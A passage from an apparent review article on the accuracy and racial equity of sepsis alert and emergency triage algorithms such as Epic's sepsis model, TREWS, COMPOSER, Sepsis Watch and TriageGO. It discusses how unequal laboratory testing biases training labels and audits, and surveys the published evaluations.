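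Dutta and colleagues' figures for Mass General Brigham have the same limitation. The model's AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.92 for Hispanic patients, 0.91 for Asian patients and 0.88 for White patients, and it was higher for Black patients than for White patients under all three definitions of sepsis. But a group's AUROC also depends on what share of its patients have minor problems. The model's AUROC was 0.92 among patients who went home from the emergency department and 0.75 among those the hospital admitted. At Johns Hopkins, Black patients went home from the emergency department more often than White patients. If that was also true at Mass General Brigham, a larger share of Black patients were easy cases for the model, which would raise the group's AUROC even if the alert worked no better for seriously ill patients.

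The length of a patient's stay distorts the measure too. Researchers usually take the highest score from the hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score from the entire stay for everyone else. At the Boston-area hospitals, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce interruptions for staff, lowered the AUROC to 0.53, because an early false alert could block a later correct one.

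Alerts could help most when the triage nurse has not recognized the danger. At Mass General Brigham, 1,738 of the patients who had sepsis had been at level 3 on arrival, more than a third of the cases with a recorded level from 1 to 4. Some of them probably developed sepsis later, so the nurse had not necessarily made a mistake. The model was better at identifying sepsis among level 3 patients (AUROC 0.88) than among level 1 patients (0.74), who already looked critically ill. Dutta and colleagues report accuracy by race and by triage level separately, so their results don't show whether the alert would find undertriaged Black patients as readily as undertriaged White patients.

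### Differences between hospitals

As with triage errors, a group can be worse off because its patients tend to use hospitals where the alert works badly. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom summarizes a study of the first model across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

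Version 2 shows a similar pattern, with a higher AUROC at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital (one that treats many poor or uninsured patients), than at the specialist centers in Michigan and Oregon. So patients who depend on public hospitals do not necessarily get a less accurate alert.

Version 1 performed much worse in Houston. Ostermayer and colleagues tested it on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments where most patients were Hispanic or Black. When they counted only sepsis that began within six hours of an alert, it caught 14.7% of cases and had a positive predictive value of 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

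Ostermayer and colleagues think, without testing it, that racial differences between their patients and those Epic used to develop the model probably contributed to the poor results. They report sepsis rates by race (4.0% for Hispanic patients, 3.8% for White patients and 3.2% for Black patients) but not the alert's accuracy by race. With 3,243 Hispanic, 1,418 Black and 568 White sepsis cases, they had far more data for such a comparison than the Boston-area study.

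Tuning the model to local patients might help, but it takes resources. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past encounters and had to match each of the model's inputs to its own records. Valan and colleagues note that tuning also requires extra expertise, staff and computing equipment. Hospitals without these can use the untuned version or stay on version 1. None of these studies measured whether poorer hospitals do so more often, though MetroHealth did tune its model.

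It isn't clear how much accuracy a hospital loses by not tuning. The untuned model's AUROC of 0.86 at the Boston-area hospitals was about the same as the tuned model's at Oregon, though the patients differed. Choosing a threshold without local testing may be the greater danger. The score that caught 60% of the included cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Epic's suggested threshold of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan. A hospital can find out how many cases a threshold would catch by running the software silently for a few months and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients, but it needs someone who can do the analysis.

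### TREWS, COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins, had more encouraging overall results. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals and had a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The version described there alerted only after a sign of organ failure, which reduces false alarms but made it warn later than a purely predictive model could.

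*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that mortality among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. Researchers did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow responses. Clinicians may have responded more slowly on crowded shifts, when care was worse for other reasons, or to patients with unusual symptoms who were harder to treat.

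These TREWS figures combine all patients, so they can't show whether the system helped some groups more than others. That matters particularly for TREWS because it learns from how clinicians respond. If they dismissed correct alerts more often for one group, the system could learn to treat similar patients as lower risk.

San Diego's model, COMPOSER, is a neural network that uses vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, medications, age and sex. When a patient's data differ too much from its training data, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk. This cuts false alarms, but it could also leave patients from groups that were rare in the training data without a risk estimate. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) does not break down the indeterminate cases by race.

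A study at two emergency departments compared 5,065 patients with sepsis seen before COMPOSER began alerting nurses with 1,152 seen afterwards. After the alerts began, 9.5% of patients died in the hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends predicted 11.4% without the alerts, with an interval of 9.8% to 13.0%. The difference amounts to about 22 fewer deaths in five months. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and more than half the time nurses answered that they would notify a physician immediately. Patients whose nurses gave that answer received antibiotics sooner.

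A before-and-after comparison can mislead if the alert changes which patients count as having sepsis. Staff identified about 7.2 cases a day before the alert and 7.9 after it. If the extra cases were mild ones that clinicians would otherwise have missed or left untreated, the death rate would fall even if the alert saved no lives. The second period was also mostly winter, when infections are more common. However, patients' median organ-failure score at the onset of sepsis was 2 in both periods, which is evidence against a shift toward milder cases.

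Deaths fell significantly at the safety-net hospital but not at the university's specialist hospital, which alone does not establish that the alert's effect differed between them. If it did, an alert might help most where patients had been getting slower care, and so narrow a gap between hospitals. The main results do not break down deaths by race, although 28% of the patients were Hispanic and 10% were Black.

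Duke's Sepsis Watch has the clearest published comparison by race, though only for AUROC. In the Ohio study, Valan and colleagues applied it to 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments that were not involved in its development. The last column of the table shows the share of sepsis cases it would have detected if each department had set its threshold so that 20% of alerts were correct.

| Emergency department | Encounters by Black patients | AUROC, White patients | AUROC, Black patients | Sensitivity, all patients |
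|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 36,431 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 76.2% |
| Barberton | 6,545 | 0.901 | 0.920 | 70.9% |
| Green | 2,436 | 0.957 | 0.983 | 27.0% |
| Wadsworth | 279 | 0.926 | 0.974 | 61.2% |

At Akron City, where the numbers are large enough to be reliable, the model ranked Black and White patients about equally well. The Wadsworth figure for Black patients means almost nothing, because they had only about five sepsis cases in two years if their rate matched that of other patients there. Valan and colleagues credit the even results partly to training data in which 30% of patients were Black. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training a second model on less diverse data.

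The same model's performance varied widely between sites. At Green, a small emergency department without its own hospital, a threshold at which 20% of alerts were correct would have missed almost three-quarters of sepsis cases. Only 1% of Green's encounters involved sepsis, compared with almost 4% at Akron City. When a condition is rarer, a larger share of alerts is false at any given threshold.

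### What trials have tested

Few randomized trials have tested whether alerts help patients. Boussina and colleagues describe one with 142 patients in hospital wards and intensive care, in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened stays. In another small trial, at a single center, patients whose clinicians received the first Epic model's scores had more days alive and out of the hospital over 28 days. Boussina and colleagues mention no results by race for either trial, and a trial of 142 patients is too small to provide useful ones, because a group that made up 10% of the patients would have about 14 people, split between those with the alert and those without.

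In *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) reviewed 34 studies, most of which tested models on past records. The pooled AUROC was 0.913, but they estimate that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUROC from 0.66 to 0.98. Many of the studies reused the same few public databases, so they did not test 34 separate groups of patients. The reviewers recorded each study's country, setting, sepsis definition, handling of missing data and overall accuracy, but did not set out to collect results by race or sex.

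## Untested patients counted as healthy

Hospitals record sepsis only when someone suspected an infection, because the Sepsis-3 rules require a culture and antibiotics. The surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also requires a blood culture, according to *Limited English Proficiency and Sepsis Mortality by Race and Ethnicity*. If a man with sepsis seems merely tired and nobody cultures his blood, his record will look as if he never had an infection. Training an alert on that record teaches it to classify similar patients as healthy. An auditor who checks the alert against the same record will count its failure to flag him as correct.

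When clinicians test one group less than another, counting untested patients as healthy creates testing bias. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain that a case appears in the data only if the patient is ill and is tested for the illness. So among patients with the same complaint and vital signs, the recorded rate of illness is the true rate multiplied by the share tested, provided that clinicians have no further clue to who is ill when they choose whom to test. If 20% of such patients have sepsis in both groups, and clinicians test 90% of those in Group A and 70% of those in Group B, the records will show rates of 18% and 14%. The paper lists the research behind TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert, among the work that counts untested patients as negative.

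Some software gives a patient a low risk score simply because no laboratory result suggests otherwise. The score can reassure the clinician, who then waits longer to order the test that would have corrected it, so the score stays low. In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) call this an "awareness deadlock" and argue that it makes the alert worse than nothing. In their own data, testing closely followed suspicion. Among the patients they used to build their models, 51% of those without recorded sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of those with it.

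### When unequal testing skews a model

Unequal testing does not always make a model work less well for the undertested group than for the other group. If the two groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same risk for any given symptoms, a model that is not given each patient's group cannot treat the groups differently. It learns an average of their recorded rates, as in the earlier example of a model trained on nurses' triage levels, and understates the risk for everyone.

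Chang, Sjoding and Wiens simulated two groups with different average risks. When they hid cases in the higher-risk group, as undertesting would, the model's AUROCs for the two groups moved further apart as they hid more cases. When they hid cases in the lower-risk group instead, the AUROCs stayed within 0.01 of each other, even with nearly all of that group's cases hidden. Most ill patients were in the other group, so the model still had enough examples to learn from.

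They also simulated an illness whose warning signs differ between groups, as those of a heart attack can differ between women and men. If clinicians decide whom to test by the signs typical of men, they will miss some high-risk women, and a model trained on the results will rank those women too low. The ranking stays accurate only if the patients clinicians leave untested are those at lowest risk within each group.

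In the simulations, a patient's data determined exactly whether the patient was ill, which is never true of sepsis. The simulations also measured only how well the model ranked patients, which does not show whether an undertested group's scores reach a hospital's alert threshold.

### Testing rates in Michigan and Boston

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), from the same Michigan group, is the largest comparison of testing rates. It covers 336,824 adult emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 541,310 to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. The researchers paired each Black patient with a White patient of the same age and sex at the same hospital, with the same complaint and triage level, and dropped anyone without an exact match. That left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The table shows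 the share of patients tested and the gap in percentage points, which is positive where clinicians tested White patients more often.

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Gap in Boston (95% interval) | Gap in Michigan (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
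| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

Matching removed most of the raw difference. Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, largely because White patients were older and had more urgent triage levels. The remaining gaps are small, but the pattern was almost the same at two hospitals in different states. Matching on triage level could have hidden some bias, but the results were similar when the researchers left triage level out.

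However, clinicians ordered troponin tests, which detect heart damage, more often for Black patients, so these figures do not show a general reluctance to test them. The researchers say they cannot tell whether Black patients had too few blood cultures or White patients too many. Part of the gap may come from admission rates, because hospitals test admitted patients more, and in Boston they admitted 37.7% of the matched White patients but 35.0% of the matched Black patients. Exact matching on the wording of the complaint also removed about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston. The remaining patients probably had common complaints, whereas sepsis often causes vague symptoms.

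According to a University of Michigan news release, *Accounting for bias in medical data*, testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for White patients, a larger gap than any in the table.

### How much a gap of one point can matter

Clinicians order blood cultures for only about one patient in ten, so a difference of 0.9 percentage points means Black patients had roughly 9% fewer. How many sepsis cases go unrecorded as a result depends on which patients were not tested.

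Suppose each group has 1,000 matched patients, 30 of them with sepsis. Clinicians culture 103 of the White patients and find all 30 cases, but they culture about nine fewer of the Black patients. If those nine were as likely to have sepsis as the patients clinicians culture, two or three of them would be septic, and the records would omit about 9% of the Black patients' cases. The records would omit almost none if clinicians skipped only patients who barely seemed to need a culture, and 30% if all nine were septic.

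A hospital could narrow this range by comparing how often cultures lead to a sepsis diagnosis in each group. If they lead to a diagnosis more often in Black patients, clinicians may be waiting for stronger signs before testing them. This comparison can be misleading, because cultures will lead to a diagnosis more often in a group with more obviously ill patients, even if clinicians apply the same standard to everyone. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens suggest statistical tests that estimate the level of risk at which clinicians decide to test patients in each group.

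### After suspicion, and before it

Once clinicians have recognized sepsis, the evidence of unequal testing is weak. The lactate study, *Potential source of bias in AI models*, covered 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis at the same Boston hospital. Black patients had slightly higher odds than White patients of a lactate test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, interval 1.06 to 1.34). Hispanic patients, Asian patients and patients with limited English had about the same odds as the comparison groups. Over the whole stay, women had 6% fewer lactate tests than men, and patients with private insurance had 7% more than others. But the study leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody suspected, because everyone in it had met the Sepsis-3 criteria and so had already had a culture ordered by a clinician.

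Studies of children look closer to the point when a clinician first suspects illness. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Department Care and Health Outcomes* used a national survey of US emergency visits from 2005 to 2016 and found that Black children had 24% lower odds of a blood test than White children, after adjustment for triage level and other factors. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 0.76, which suggests that the analysis treated the survey's national estimates as if researchers had observed every visit. The gap may be real, but it is far less certain than that interval implies.

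Delayed tests can distort the data, as missing tests do. In 2019, Duke University began developing a sepsis algorithm for children. Its developers defined sepsis by vital signs and laboratory results to avoid the biases in billing data, and they checked the algorithm's accuracy by race after every change. Nearly three years later, according to the health-policy news organization Tradeoffs (2023), Duke researcher Ganga Moorthy showed them that physicians had taken longer to order blood tests for Hispanic children with sepsis than for White children. She suspected that physicians took illness in White children more seriously, or that waits for interpreters caused the delay.

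Mark Sendak, who led the data work, gave an example on the Tradeoffs podcast. Two septic children arrive together with the same symptoms, but one family speaks English and the other Spanish. If staff take up to two hours longer to test the child from the Spanish-speaking family, the records will show that child developing sepsis up to two hours later. An algorithm trained on many such records could learn that Hispanic children become septic more slowly.

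The same delay in testing can make an alert look better in an audit than it is. Say both children are septic at noon and the alert goes off for both at 12:30. If the second child waits longer for a test, and the records put the onset of sepsis at 1:00 for the first child and 3:00 for the second, the auditor will credit the alert with half an hour's warning for the first and two and a half hours' for the second.

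After weeks of further testing, the Duke team concluded that its algorithm predicted sepsis equally fast for all patients. Sendak's best guess was that Duke had treated too few septic children for the algorithm to learn the delay, which did not comfort him. Such delays may also vary between hospitals. *Triage Temperature and Timeliness of Sepsis Interventions in a Pediatric Emergency Department* followed 385 children and found no significant difference by race or ethnicity in the time to antibiotics. The estimates suggested slightly faster treatment for Black and Hispanic children, but with wide margins of error.

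### An audit that finds no gap

Suppose two groups each have 100 patients with sepsis. Clinicians recognize and record 90 cases in Group A and 70 in Group B. An alert flags 60% of the recorded cases in each group. It flags only 20% of the unrecorded cases, because its developers trained it on data in which such patients counted as healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 |
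| Recorded cases | 90 | 70 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 54 | 42 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 2 | 6 |
| Sensitivity in the audit | 54 of 90 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
| True sensitivity | 56 of 100 (56%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

An auditor who has only the records finds no difference. The true gap is eight points, which is the 20-point difference in recording rates multiplied by the 40-point difference in how often the alert catches recorded and unrecorded cases (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). There would be no gap if hospitals recorded sepsis equally well in both groups, or if the alert caught unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones. The alert caught eight patients whose sepsis was never recorded, and the audit also counts them as false alarms. This lowers the alert's measured positive predictive value, and more so in Group B, where it found more cases that clinicians had missed.

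The example uses a large recording gap to make the arithmetic clear. If the records missed 9% more of Group B's cases than of Group A's, as in the middle estimate for the Boston cultures, they would contain 82 of Group B's cases instead of 70. The true sensitivities would then be 56% for Group A and about 53% for Group B. The example also assumes that an alert is three times as good at finding the cases clinicians recognize as the cases they miss, which is uncertain because nobody has a list of the missed cases.

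The audit of version 2 of Epic's model relied on the Sepsis-3 rules, so it also counted untested patients as healthy, a limitation Wong and colleagues acknowledge. Hospitals recorded sepsis in 2.1% of Black patients' encounters and 4.2% of White patients', and the Black rate was lower in each of the four health systems. A gap in culture testing like the one in Boston is much too small to explain a twofold difference, so age probably accounts for much of it.

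In the same data, 1,568 of the 2,474 patients who died within 30 days had no recorded sepsis. Most presumably died of something else, but any patients who died of unrecognized sepsis would be among them. If physicians reviewed the charts of a few hundred of these patients without seeing their race, a hospital could estimate how many cases it had missed in each racial group.

Alerts can also influence which cases enter the record. If an alert prompts a nurse to ask for a culture, the patient may become a recorded case, and the alert then counts as correct. If there is no alert and nobody orders a culture, the absence of an alert also counts as correct. Wong and colleagues note that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They add that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 replaced version 1. That is reassuring about the switch, but version 1 had already been alerting staff at all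 four health systems, so the comparison cannot show how alerts in general affect the records.

### Training on tested patients only

One remedy is to train the model only on patients whom clinicians tested, because their results are known. This removes the false negatives, but it works for untested patients only if they are as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same recorded data. They are often less likely to be ill, because clinicians also act on signs that are not in the record. The model will then overstate the risk of untested patients, as the one in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart-attack study probably did.

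Checking a model only on tested patients has the same weakness. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses a starker case, comatose patients after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered, so the doctors' decisions determine which patients have known outcomes.

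Two hospitals that test the same share of their patients can have very different errors in their data, depending on which patients go untested. In a simulation, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) made outcomes increasingly likely to be missing for older patients, who were at higher risk, while keeping the total number of known outcomes roughly constant.

### Estimating illness in the untested

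*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a method that keeps every patient in the dataset. It is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical technique that alternates between guessing missing values and refitting a model to the guesses.

1. Train a first model on tested patients only, to estimate the risk of illness.
2. Train a second model to estimate how likely clinicians were to test each patient, from the patient's data and race.
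3. Give every patient a provisional label. Tested patients keep their results. An untested patient gets the first model's estimate, so someone with a 30% risk counts as 0.3 of a case instead of zero.
4. Refit the first model to these labels, with an added term that lowers the estimates of untested patients. It lowers them most if clinicians usually tested similar patients, and leaves them alone if clinicians never did.
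5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

Step 4 makes up for unequal testing. Clinicians tested fewer patients in the disadvantaged group, so the added term lowers that group's estimates less. The finished model does not need a patient's race as an input, because only the model in step 2 uses it.

Chang and Wiens tested the method on 5,301 Black and White patients from an intensive care database. Clinicians had ordered blood cultures for about 90% of them, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as the truth. They then hid some of the diagnoses to simulate one group being 1.5 times as likely to be tested as the other. A model trained on the recorded diagnoses had a median AUROC of 0.633. With the altered data, the method reached 0.620 and the best alternative reached 0.593. The University of Michigan reports that the model did worse than chance when it used the altered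 data without correction.

The method recovered most of the performance lost to the missing diagnoses. But 0.633 is a poor score for a sepsis model, far below what Epic's version 2 achieved, so the experiment does not show that the correction would help an alert good enough to use. Three of the eight alternatives left a smaller gap in accuracy between the two groups, although one of these ranked patients much worse than chance. In the test, the 10% of patients without cultures were also assumed to be healthy, which is the assumption the method is meant to avoid.

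In a separate simulation with invented patients, where clinicians tested a quarter of them, training on tested patients alone had a slightly higher median AUROC (0.815 against 0.787) but a much lower worst result (0.623 against 0.768). Chang and Wiens report that training on tested patients is sufficient when testing rates are high. At very low rates, no method closed the gap between groups well, and Chang says in a slide presentation, *Measuring and Mitigating the Impact of Biases in Laboratory Testing*, that training on tested patients alone eventually fails.

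The method also assumes that race affects who gets a test but not who is ill among patients with the same recorded data. This assumption fails for pulse oximeter readings, because Black patients are more likely to have low oxygen than other patients with the same reading, and the method cannot detect this.

### Using data that every patient has

Prasad and colleagues tried to break the awareness deadlock by leaving tests out of the model's inputs. Their first model used only age, sex and measurements nurses take from nearly everyone at triage, such as blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation. It had an AUROC of 0.77 on patients held back from training, and between 0.74 and 0.79 on later patients at four hospitals. A second model, which added any major existing illness and a clinician's answers to three yes-or-no questions after the triage interview, reached 0.83. qSOFA, a simple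 bedside score for sepsis, reached 0.63 in the same patients.

These figures are somewhat lower than those of the best alerts that use laboratory results, but this kind of model can run before anyone decides whether a patient needs a blood test. Researchers answered the three questions from patients' charts, so nobody has shown that busy triage staff would answer them equally well. The researchers found no sign that the second model was less accurate for women or for patients who were not White, but only about 15 of the 254 septic patients in the held-back group were Black, so the researchers could have detected only a very large difference.

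This remedy changes the model's inputs but not its training target. The model still learned from a definition of sepsis that depends on a blood culture, so patients who were never cultured still counted as healthy. A developer would also have to change the target to an outcome that hospitals record without a test, such as death within 30 days. Deaths are rare, but a fall in blood pressure below a set limit is common. In the training data, it happened in the emergency department to 75% of patients with sepsis, but also to 28% of those without it. Nurses measure blood pressure more often in patients who worry them, so this outcome also has some testing bias.

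### Testing patients whom nobody suspected

Two further methods provide evidence about the untested patients. The first compares physicians who order cultures for many of their patients with physicians who order far fewer, which is useful because emergency patients generally don't choose their physician. If the physicians who test more find many more septic Black patients but only a few more septic White patients, their colleagues are probably missing cases among Black patients in particular. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the same idea when they compared triage shifts. But this method cannot detect patients whom every physician overlooks.

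The more direct method is to test a random sample of the patients whom clinicians left untested. A hospital would draw their blood, follow them for a few days and have physicians judge who had sepsis. Because the sample is random, the hospital doesn't need to explain why clinicians didn't test these patients. It could then check the alert against their results and add those results to the training data.

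Sepsis is rare among patients whom nobody suspects of having it, so comparing its rate between groups takes a large random sample. If 0.5% of these patients had it in one group and 1% in the other, a hospital would have to test about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could find more cases with the same number of tests by sampling more heavily from patients with abnormal vital signs and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Blood cultures miss some infections, and contamination can make a healthy patient's culture look positive, so one round of tests would not settle every case. Patients would also have to agree to a blood test that their clinician did not think they needed, and if members of one group refused more often, the sample would no longer be random.

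## Triage tools in use and how nurses take their advice

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers ran on past records. At the front desk, a nurse reads the tool's advice before deciding the patient's level, so the advice shortens a patient's wait only if it changes what the nurse does. The fullest evidence on whether it does comes from Yale New Haven Health, a Connecticut hospital system that introduced TriageGO, the Johns Hopkins triage tool, in three emergency departments between May 2021 and April 2023.

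### TriageGO in three Yale emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department began using the tool. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic study of the same visits, describes how the tool reaches a recommendation.

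1. Three models estimate the patient's chances of critical illness (death in the hospital or admission to intensive care), of emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and of hospital admission.
2. If the chance of critical illness or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise the chance of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5.
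3. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation of which details counted most. The nurse records whether they agree, and assigns the level.

Nurses rated 78.8% of critically ill patients as urgent before they had the tool and 83.1% afterwards, or about 43 more in every 1,000. The table shows how they distributed all patients across the triage levels.

| ESI level | 180 days before | 180 days after |
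|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses gave out almost exactly as many urgent levels as before, so they did not catch more critically ill patients simply by rating more people as urgent. They seem to have chosen more accurately who got those levels. The main change was that the share of patients at levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, rose by almost half.

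*AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health* (2025), a Becker's Hospital Review notice for a webinar with Jeremiah Hinson, one of the tool's developers, reports that waits also fell, with time to initial care down 33% and time to care for critically ill patients down 17.3%. The median visit shortened from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors.

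The notice also advertises the "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients", a figure that matches the relative fall in the share of patients at level 3. The evidence does not establish that the reclassification was safe, because the study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press account. The study therefore does not show whether patients fared better because of the new levels, or whether some of those newly sent to levels 4 and 5 came back sicker.

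### What else changed in those months

The hospitals did not assign patients or departments to the tool at random, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed, including the season. For both the first department to start, in May 2021, and the last, in April 2023, the 180 days before the start covered the winter and the 180 days after it covered the summer. Taylor and colleagues list seasonal trends among the study's limitations.

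For the first department, the earlier period was the covid winter of 2020 to 2021. If physicians kept scarce intensive care beds for the most obviously ill patients, nurses would have found it easier to identify the patients admitted to them, and the study would understate the tool's benefit. Retraining staff when the tool went live would have had the opposite effect, because the retraining alone might have improved nurses' triage.

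The tool can explain only part of the growth in visits. Levin and colleagues say that shorter stays made room for the 9.6% more patients whom the departments treated in the second period, but in their own model of a crowded department, a 5% shorter stay makes room for only about 5% more visits. Almost half of the increase must therefore have had another source, as must part of the extra $15.4 million in revenue that came with it.

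The people who evaluated TriageGO also have a stake in it. Levin and Hinson work for Danaher, which owns the tool's manufacturer, and are entitled to royalties. Danaher paid for the economic study, and Taylor has had research funding from Beckman Coulter, a Danaher subsidiary. Yale was still introducing the tool when Beckman Coulter (2022) announced its purchase of StoCastic, the company Johns Hopkins researchers had formed around TriageGO.

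In their economic study, Levin and colleagues estimate that a crowded hospital could spend up to $66.02 per visit on a tool that made it 5% more efficient without losing money. That figure uses their preferred accounting method, and the method policy analysts usually use gives a limit of $4.69. The return comes from treating more patients, so a hospital could earn all of it without comparing how the tool treats different groups. The study leaves equity to future work.

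### The claim about equity

Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) addressed that comparison in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page letter in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Three of the seven authors list Beckman Coulter as an affiliation. The webinar notice describes the finding as greater accuracy in detecting severe illness, "especially for marginalized groups", but gives no figures for any group.

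An effect in that direction is plausible even from a tool with no special provision for equity, because the tool can correct more misses in groups where nurses miss more patients. If nurses miss 30% of critically ill patients in one group and 20% in another, and the tool leads them to catch a third of those patients in each group, sensitivity rises by 10 points in the first group and about 7 in the second. The gap in sensitivity then shrinks from 10 points to under 7.

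Establishing this would take many patients. If 4% of the Yale visits met the definition of critical illness, there were about 3,500 such patients in each period. If 15% of them were Black and 60% White, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' gains would be about five points, so a smaller difference could plausibly be due to chance. The letter is the only published test of TriageGO's effect on equity, and the tool's developers helped write it, so its findings are better read as a promising first result than as a settled one.

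A gain in detecting critical illness is also no evidence about the thousands of patients who moved to levels 4 and 5. Those levels depend on the tool's estimate of how likely a patient is to be admitted, so they can reproduce any difference in how readily physicians admit equally ill patients, such as the one that the matched comparison of children in Boston suggests.

According to Jikguard, younger patients at Yale tended to move to less urgent levels and older patients to more urgent ones. Young people are less often seriously ill, so many of these changes are probably correct. However, the Kaiser Permanente audit found that adults under 30 were already more likely to be undertriaged than people aged 80 or over. Where Black patients are younger on average than White patients, as at Mass General Brigham, a tool that moves young patients down will also move Black patients down more often.

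Patients moved down from level 3 to level 4 can be seen sooner, because departments often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to the fast track, while patients at level 3 wait longest. This helps someone with a sprained ankle. Someone with early sepsis might also be seen sooner, but by staff who expect a minor problem.

Patients can be skipped in line even when their triage level is correct. A Yale study, as described by Yale Daily News, found that Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients and those on Medicaid were more likely than others to be skipped at Yale New Haven Hospital's emergency department. TriageGO recommends a level but does not choose whom staff call next, so a hospital could assign fairer levels and still have this gap.

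### How few other tests there are

*Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (2025), a review, found only six eligible studies in 119 records. It lists equity and outcomes that matter to patients among the gaps in the evidence.

Ashour's (2026) systematic review, published in October, included 27 studies of digital triage from 2010 to 2025. In the four studies of adult emergency patients whose results could be pooled, models predicted critical care or deterioration with an AUROC of 0.874, so there is little doubt that such models are accurate on past data. But the review's findings on equity were projections that depended on assumptions, not results observed in patients. The review's search period ran for ten months after the Yale letter came out.

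Ashour also projects that, per 10,000 visits, triage with a model would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly rate 45 to 120 more patients as urgent, or three to four false alarms for each extra patient caught. If their figures reflect the tool, the Yale departments did better, since they caught more critically ill patients without rating more patients as urgent.

Hospitals are already adopting algorithmic triage tools, although the evidence on them is incomplete. UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts is introducing KATE, the commercial tool whose accuracy study used corrected nurse scores, in seven emergency departments after a pilot that began in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UMass Memorial expands AI triage tool to 5 more hospitals*. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai use another system, which reads vital signs from the hospital's records, analyzes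 the wording of the complaint and recommends one of four triage levels.

The largest comparison outside Yale does not help much. Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, allocated 18,000 adults at one Istanbul hospital to three groups of 6,000. Nurses triaged one group with Infermedica, a commercial symptom-assessment program, another with the ESI, and the third with the Manchester Triage System, a five-level scale common in Europe. The average wait was 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI, and 35 with the Manchester system. The Infermedica group's odds of dying in the department were 39% lower than the ESI group's.

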